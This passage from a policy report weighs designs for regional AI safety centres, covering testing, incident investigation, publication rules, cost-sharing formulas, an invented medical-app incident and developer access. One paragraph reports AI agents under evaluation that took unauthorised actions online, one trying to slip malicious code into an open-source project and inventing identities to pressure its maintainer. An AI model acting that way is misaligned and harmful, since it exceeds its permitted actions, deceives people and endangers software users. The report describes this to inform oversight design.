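| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Coordinating network | Advice | None | Unsettled | Member governments |
| African institute proposals | Mostly a hub | Testing, advice | None | Mostly undecided | National regulators |
| EU AI Office | Regional authority | Testing, advice, follow-up of incident reports | Can demand access, restrict models and fine companies | EU budget | European Commission, subject to the EU's court |
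| International network of AI institutes | Coordinating network | Testing | None | Each member pays for its own work | Each member |
| OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation | No shared body; OpenAI invited outsiders | Investigation | None | Unpaid researchers, free computing from OpenAI | OpenAI agreed the scope; the researchers reached their own conclusions |
| ZaZiBoNa (medicines) | Coordinating network | Testing, advice | None of its own | Companies, national regulators and donors | National regulators |
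| ABACC (nuclear material) | Joint agency | Testing | Treaty right to inspect | Two governments, equally | ABACC on its findings, governments on what to do |
| BAGAIA (air accidents) | Joint agency | Investigation, advice | Whatever a country delegates | Members and donors | Country where the accident happened, unless it delegates the report |
| ECDC and Africa CDC (disease) | Hubs | Advice, help in outbreaks | ECDC none; Africa CDC can declare an emergency | ECDC mainly the EU budget; Africa CDC mostly donors | National governments |

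Only the AI Office can fine a company or take its product off the market. In the other cases, governments kept those powers, which probably made the shared bodies easier to join. The working bodies also depend on national staff. ABACC borrows its inspectors, ZaZiBoNa its assessors and BAGAIA its investigators, while ECDC relies on data from national health agencies. A country that joins a shared centre therefore still needs a few staff of its own.

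The bodies differ most in why others cooperate with them. Drug companies want permission to sell, Brazil and Argentina each want to see the other's nuclear sites, and countries that help with a foreign air accident expect help in return. Outside the EU, AI developers have no comparable reason to cooperate, so a new centre should start with work that needs little from them.

### Who runs the tests

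The simplest arrangement is a central laboratory. It lets rare specialists work together and gives every member scores from the same set-up. It can also start with free software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing framework. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it.

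Pay is harder to arrange. Germany decided in June 2026 to found a national institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) links pay and flexibility to a case for making it a limited company (GmbH). A regional centre could set its own salary scale in its founding agreement.

Members could instead split the work by speciality. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that some institutes might concentrate on responding to incidents and others on technical evaluation, so that they compete less for the same people. But it warns that relying heavily on a partner could do harm if a political change ended the cooperation. The American centre received a new name and mission in 2025 after a change of government, and a region that relied on a centre like that for all its tests of one risk could have lost those tests.

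Giving each field a backup country would reduce this risk. Suppose eight countries choose four fields: medical tools, cyberattacks, public services, and AI agents. Four countries each lead a field, and the other four each act as deputy in one. The deputy reruns a tenth of the leader's tests every year and keeps a working copy of the software. Each country then has only one field to learn well, and the deputies independently check the leaders' work. Language tests would stay with the countries where each language is spoken.

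Specialisation works only if members accept one another's results. *Safer together* proposes that institutes recognise each other's evaluations, so that developers don't face the same test several times. Members would first have to agree on a common test environment, as the Korea–Singapore test showed.

A centre could also buy tests from outside evaluators, which makes sense for rare needs such as an annual test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help set requirements for evaluators and Britain's accreditation service to certify the firms that meet them. Buyers would then have a dependable list of suppliers. The proposal is partly meant to help British firms win contracts, and a region without such firms would send its money abroad. Like the European Commission, the centre would still need its own specialists to check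 the suppliers' work.

For most regions, the best start is a small central team that covers common products and shared languages. Dividing the work among members by speciality becomes attractive once several of them have capable testers, which may take years in Southeast Asia or Africa.

### Who investigates

A standing team can start work within hours, but it may have little to do between serious cases. A roster of specialists with other jobs costs less. If the centre investigated six serious incidents a year and called up five people for 15 working days each time, it would need 450 person-days a year, about what two full-time employees work. But two employees couldn't supply the same mix of skills, such as reading server logs, interviewing nurses and analysing a model's behaviour.

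A roster of specialists fails when their employers won't release them, so members should settle in advance who pays the specialists, how quickly they must travel and who covers their usual work. Two or three permanent staff could receive reports, tell victims which records to preserve and choose the team, and the specialists on the roster would do the rest.

Delegating a whole case to another country or region takes longer to arrange, but the centre needs that option for any incident in which it was involved. Before the first such case, it could sign an agreement with a national institute elsewhere, including a fixed fee and a promise that the investigators may publish their findings.

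### Public or confidential advice

Keeping advice confidential can mislead the public. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that companies can mention government testing in their reports on a model without disclosing what the testers found, what the companies changed, or whether the institute thought the changes were adequate.

Publishing everything also has a drawback. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) note in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that companies may be less willing to agree to voluntary testing if they know that the results will be shared widely. This matters much more for unreleased models than for products already on sale, which a centre can test without the company's agreement.

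The centre could set its publication rules before each test, so that nobody negotiates over them after seeing the results. For public products, it would publish the version, date, method and verdict, and hold back only instructions that would help an attacker. For unreleased models, it could agree to wait until release before publishing. A ministry deciding whether to buy a product could receive the findings privately for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, before publication.

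### Should one body do all three jobs?

The main argument for a single body is that specialists are scarce. An engineer who has spent months testing a medical chatbot knows how it tends to fail, and can use that knowledge to help investigate when the chatbot harms someone and to explain the problem to a minister. Three small bodies would each need a director, secure computers and a legal team, and would compete for the same few specialists.

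Separating investigators from testers protects investigations from two conflicts of interest. First, the centre may have approved the product that failed, as the Interstate Aviation Committee could have approved an aircraft whose failure it later investigated. Second, Wählisch argues that an institute needs a company's cooperation to run meaningful tests, so it could lose access to the company's models if it criticises the company harshly. An investigator who shares a budget and a director with the testers would also feel pressure to avoid such criticism.

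Testers can also cause incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. To its credit, the institute's own team found and disclosed the problem, but Wählisch recommends an independent process for reviewing serious incidents at Germany's new institute.

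A centre can do both testing and advisory work without much trouble, provided that it doesn't choose suppliers for ministries. Its investigation unit needs more independence. The unit could share the building, the computers and some engineers, but it should have its own head, a protected budget and the right to publish without the centre director's approval. Engineers who tested a product could answer the investigators' questions about it but shouldn't write the findings. If the centre's own tests caused the incident, or missed a fault they should have found, outsiders should investigate.

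Fines and bans would stay with national regulators, or with a separate regional one, so that witnesses have less reason to hold back.

### What sharing saves

A simple formula shows when a shared centre costs less than separate institutes. Its terms are:

- *n*, the number of countries;
- *F*, the annual fixed cost of an institute, such as test software, core specialists and secure computing, which stays the same however many countries it serves;
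- *v*, the annual cost of serving one country, including tests in its languages and visits to its hospitals;
- *C*, the annual cost of coordination, such as meetings, translation, travel and legal work.

Separate institutes cost *n*(*F* + *v*), while a shared one costs *F* + *nv* + *C*. Sharing therefore saves (*n* − 1)*F* − *C*, which is positive when (*n* − 1)*F* is greater than *C*. The local cost *v* cancels because someone has to do that work either way.

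For eight countries, with *F* at $4 million, *v* at $1 million and *C* at $3 million, separate institutes would cost $40 million a year in total and a shared one $15 million, a saving of $25 million. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates from a real centre. Separate institutes would be cheaper only if coordination cost more than $28 million a year.

The shared centre saves money only if countries would otherwise have built their own institutes. For eight governments that now spend nothing, it adds $15 million in spending. Some countries may also keep a national institute after joining. Germany is founding one even though the EU already has the AI Office. If *k* of the eight keep theirs, the saving falls to (*n* − *k* − 1)*F* − *C*. The saving is $13 million if three countries keep theirs and $1 million if six do. If seven do, the shared centre adds $3 million to the total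 cost.

Coordination may become more expensive as members join, so a larger group isn't always better. Suppose *C* is proportional to the number of pairs of countries. Eight countries form 28 pairs, so each pair costs about $107,000. On the same assumptions, one centre for all 55 African Union members would save about $57 million a year compared with 55 institutes, while five centres with 11 members each would save about $171 million. This is a pessimistic model of coordination, because a secretariat spares members from dealing with each other one by one. But it suggests that an African centre might work better with regional branches, like those of Africa CDC.

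### How members could split the bill

Equal shares are simple, but they are hard on small countries. *Safer together* mentions contributions in proportion to GDP, which are easier on small countries but may drive the largest one away. A compromise is to charge everyone a minimum and divide the rest by income:

*contribution* = *f* + *s*(*B* − *nf*)

Here *f* is the minimum, or floor, *B* is the centre's budget and *s* is the country's share of the members' combined national income. With a budget of $15 million and a floor of $500,000, the eight floors raise $4 million and leave $11 million to divide.

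| Country's share of combined income | By income alone | With a floor | Cost of its own institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6 million | $4.9 million | $5 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million | $1.6 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $150,000 | $610,000 | $5 million |

If contributions depended only on income, the largest country would pay more than its own institute would cost. Even with the floor, it would save almost nothing. Members could cap each contribution at a quarter of the budget. The largest country would then pay $3.75 million, and the other seven would share the $1.15 million it no longer paid. A cap would also make the centre less vulnerable if that country stopped paying.

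The centre would also need a reserve, because BAGAIA's members have often paid late. On this budget, six months of spending would be $7.5 million, which members could build up over several years.

### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. Clinics in several of the eight countries use a foreign company's app to calculate medicine doses. After an overnight update, the app converts a child's weight from kilograms to pounds but treats the result as kilograms, so it recommends about 2.2 times the right dose. Six children fall ill in country A, four in country B and one in country C. Day 1 is the day a hospital in country A suspects the app.

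| Design | Day 1 | Day 30 | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating network | Country A's ministry stops clinics using the app; the secretariat forwards its warning | Countries A and B compare their findings; C may still blame a nurse | Each country has its own report, and the secretariat circulates guidance |
| Hub | The ministry stops the app; the centre reproduces the fault and warns all eight countries | The centre publishes its tests; national officials investigate the clinics | The centre checks doses after every update; each ministry decides whether to use the app again |
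| Joint agency | The ministry stops the app; the agency tells the clinics which records to keep and asks countries A, B and C to delegate the case | One team has interviewed staff in all three countries and issues a preliminary report | The agency publishes the causes and its recommendations, and governments have replied |
| Regional authority | The ministry stops the app; the authority orders the company to preserve its records | The authority has examined the company's records and can restrict the app in all eight countries | The company has fixed the app and may be contesting a fine in court |

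Country A's ministry acts first in every design, because nobody else can reach its clinics as quickly. The regional centre matters most to country C, where a single child's illness could easily be put down to an ordinary mistake, and to the five countries where nobody has yet fallen ill.

The hub has only a short time to find the fault, because if the company corrected the app on day 2, a test on day 3 would find nothing wrong. The hub should therefore start testing on day 1 and ask clinics that day to save the app's answers and version number. The joint agency could establish how nurses used the app and why nobody questioned the doses. But without the company's help, neither body could find out how the faulty update passed the company's checks.

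A regional authority could demand that information, though the threat of a fine might make the company's engineers less candid. Even in the EU, the AI Office might not lead such a case, because national authorities supervise AI in medical devices.

For most regions, the best choice is probably a hub whose members have already signed a delegation agreement. The hub could issue warnings and run tests on the first day, and a team from the roster could take over the investigation within a week. This would take longer to negotiate than a hub alone, but would need no new power over companies.

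Help might also come from the developer's home country. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A regional centre would benefit only if the US government shared what it learned. A dosing error also might not count as a security incident.

### Will developers refuse access?

Some will, and their governments may tell them to. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes the request that interrupted Britain's access in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wanted the United States to test new models first, so that it could secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned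 after 17 days, but that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

The EU has had some success in getting access to models, though it had to wait. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express in September 2026, says the agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 after negotiations. Anthropic had been giving the model to a limited number of approved partners since June. ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models. A Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not the AI Office's legal powers. A smaller or poorer region would probably wait longer than three months.

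A centre that concentrates on public products, open models and victims' records would need far less from developers. Even Britain may need to rely less on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to strengthen the market for independent evaluators and do more research on verifying and tracing what AI agents do.

A centre can also question developers without access to their models. According to Constantin, the AI Office asks developers whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of. Governments could put the same question in their purchasing contracts and refuse to buy from a company that wouldn't answer.

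### Will the host country dominate?

A host gains jobs, visitors and easier access to the centre's staff. Cities value these benefits enough that Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are all competing to host Germany's national institute. Governments would probably compete at least as hard for a regional centre.

*Safer together* compares three ways to host a secretariat. A permanent office in one country is stable and can build up local contacts, but others may see it as biased. Rotating the office between countries spreads influence, but priorities shift and knowledge is lost. An existing international organisation can offer legal immunity and a fair way to collect money, but it may be slow and find it harder to work with companies.

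A laboratory can't move its computers and engineers every year, so rotation would suit it less well than a committee. The centre could stay in one place while the chair of its board rotates. Members could require the director to come from outside the host country and limit the host's nationals to a third of the professional staff. They could also give each country one vote, however much it pays. ABACC shares control more strictly, with equal staffing and a yearly swap of its top posts.

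The strongest country would still have influence through its expertise. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested giving the countries with the most developed institutes permanent places in the international network's secretariat and rotating the other places. The same arrangement in a regional centre would keep experienced people in charge, but it would favour Singapore in Southeast Asia and probably Nigeria in West Africa. It would be better to have the strongest member train deputies from other countries, with a date by which they should be able to run the tests alone.

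### Will consensus weaken the findings?

If all eight governments must approve a report, a government it embarrasses can delay it or demand softer wording. To prevent this, governments would agree on the centre's budget, priorities and rules for choosing cases, while the scientists or investigators would decide what their evidence shows.

Governments should still have a chance to correct mistakes. The centre could give them a limited time to comment, as countries have on a draft air accident report, and then publish on a fixed date. A government that still disagreed could attach its own statement. When experts disagreed among themselves, the centre could print both views and the vote. The EU's scientific panel can likewise send an alert with the support of a simple majority of its members.

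To protect Germany's institute from political pressure, Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. A regional centre would need these protections even more, because a member angered by a finding could leave. Five-year funding commitments would make leaving slower and more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. Some governments might also refuse to join a centre that could criticise them. A smaller group that accepts the centre's freedom to publish would be more useful than a larger one whose members can veto any finding.

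### Would a global body do better?

A global body could make sense for risks that are much the same everywhere, such as a model's ability to help design a biological weapon. One good test could serve every country, and a developer would have to give only one set of testers access to its model. But it would be difficult to get rival powers to agree on the testers.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as a body for global governance. They included Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). A global body faces the problem of a widening divide between the US and China, the subject of the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). American developers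 are unlikely to give unreleased models to a body in which China has a leading role, and China would have similar doubts about one led by the US.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could set AI safety standards:

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies | High | Low | High |
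| The United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| A globally inclusive group | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are the authors' judgements and concern standards, not testing or investigations, but they still suggest a sensible way to divide the work. A global group could define terms and incident categories, which benefit from wide agreement, while smaller groups do the work that has to keep up with new models. A regional centre would be small enough to act quickly and would have more legitimacy with its members than a group of rich countries, but it would have to build its expertise.

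Regional centres could also give more countries a say in global work. Adan, Guest and Araujo point out that it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join the international network, and suggest that many could take part through regional ones. The EU already has such a seat. If Southeast Asia or West Africa had one, its representative could share results from tests in languages that current members rarely examine. The eight countries in the cost example would need to agree on who would represent them and what that person could promise without consulting each government.
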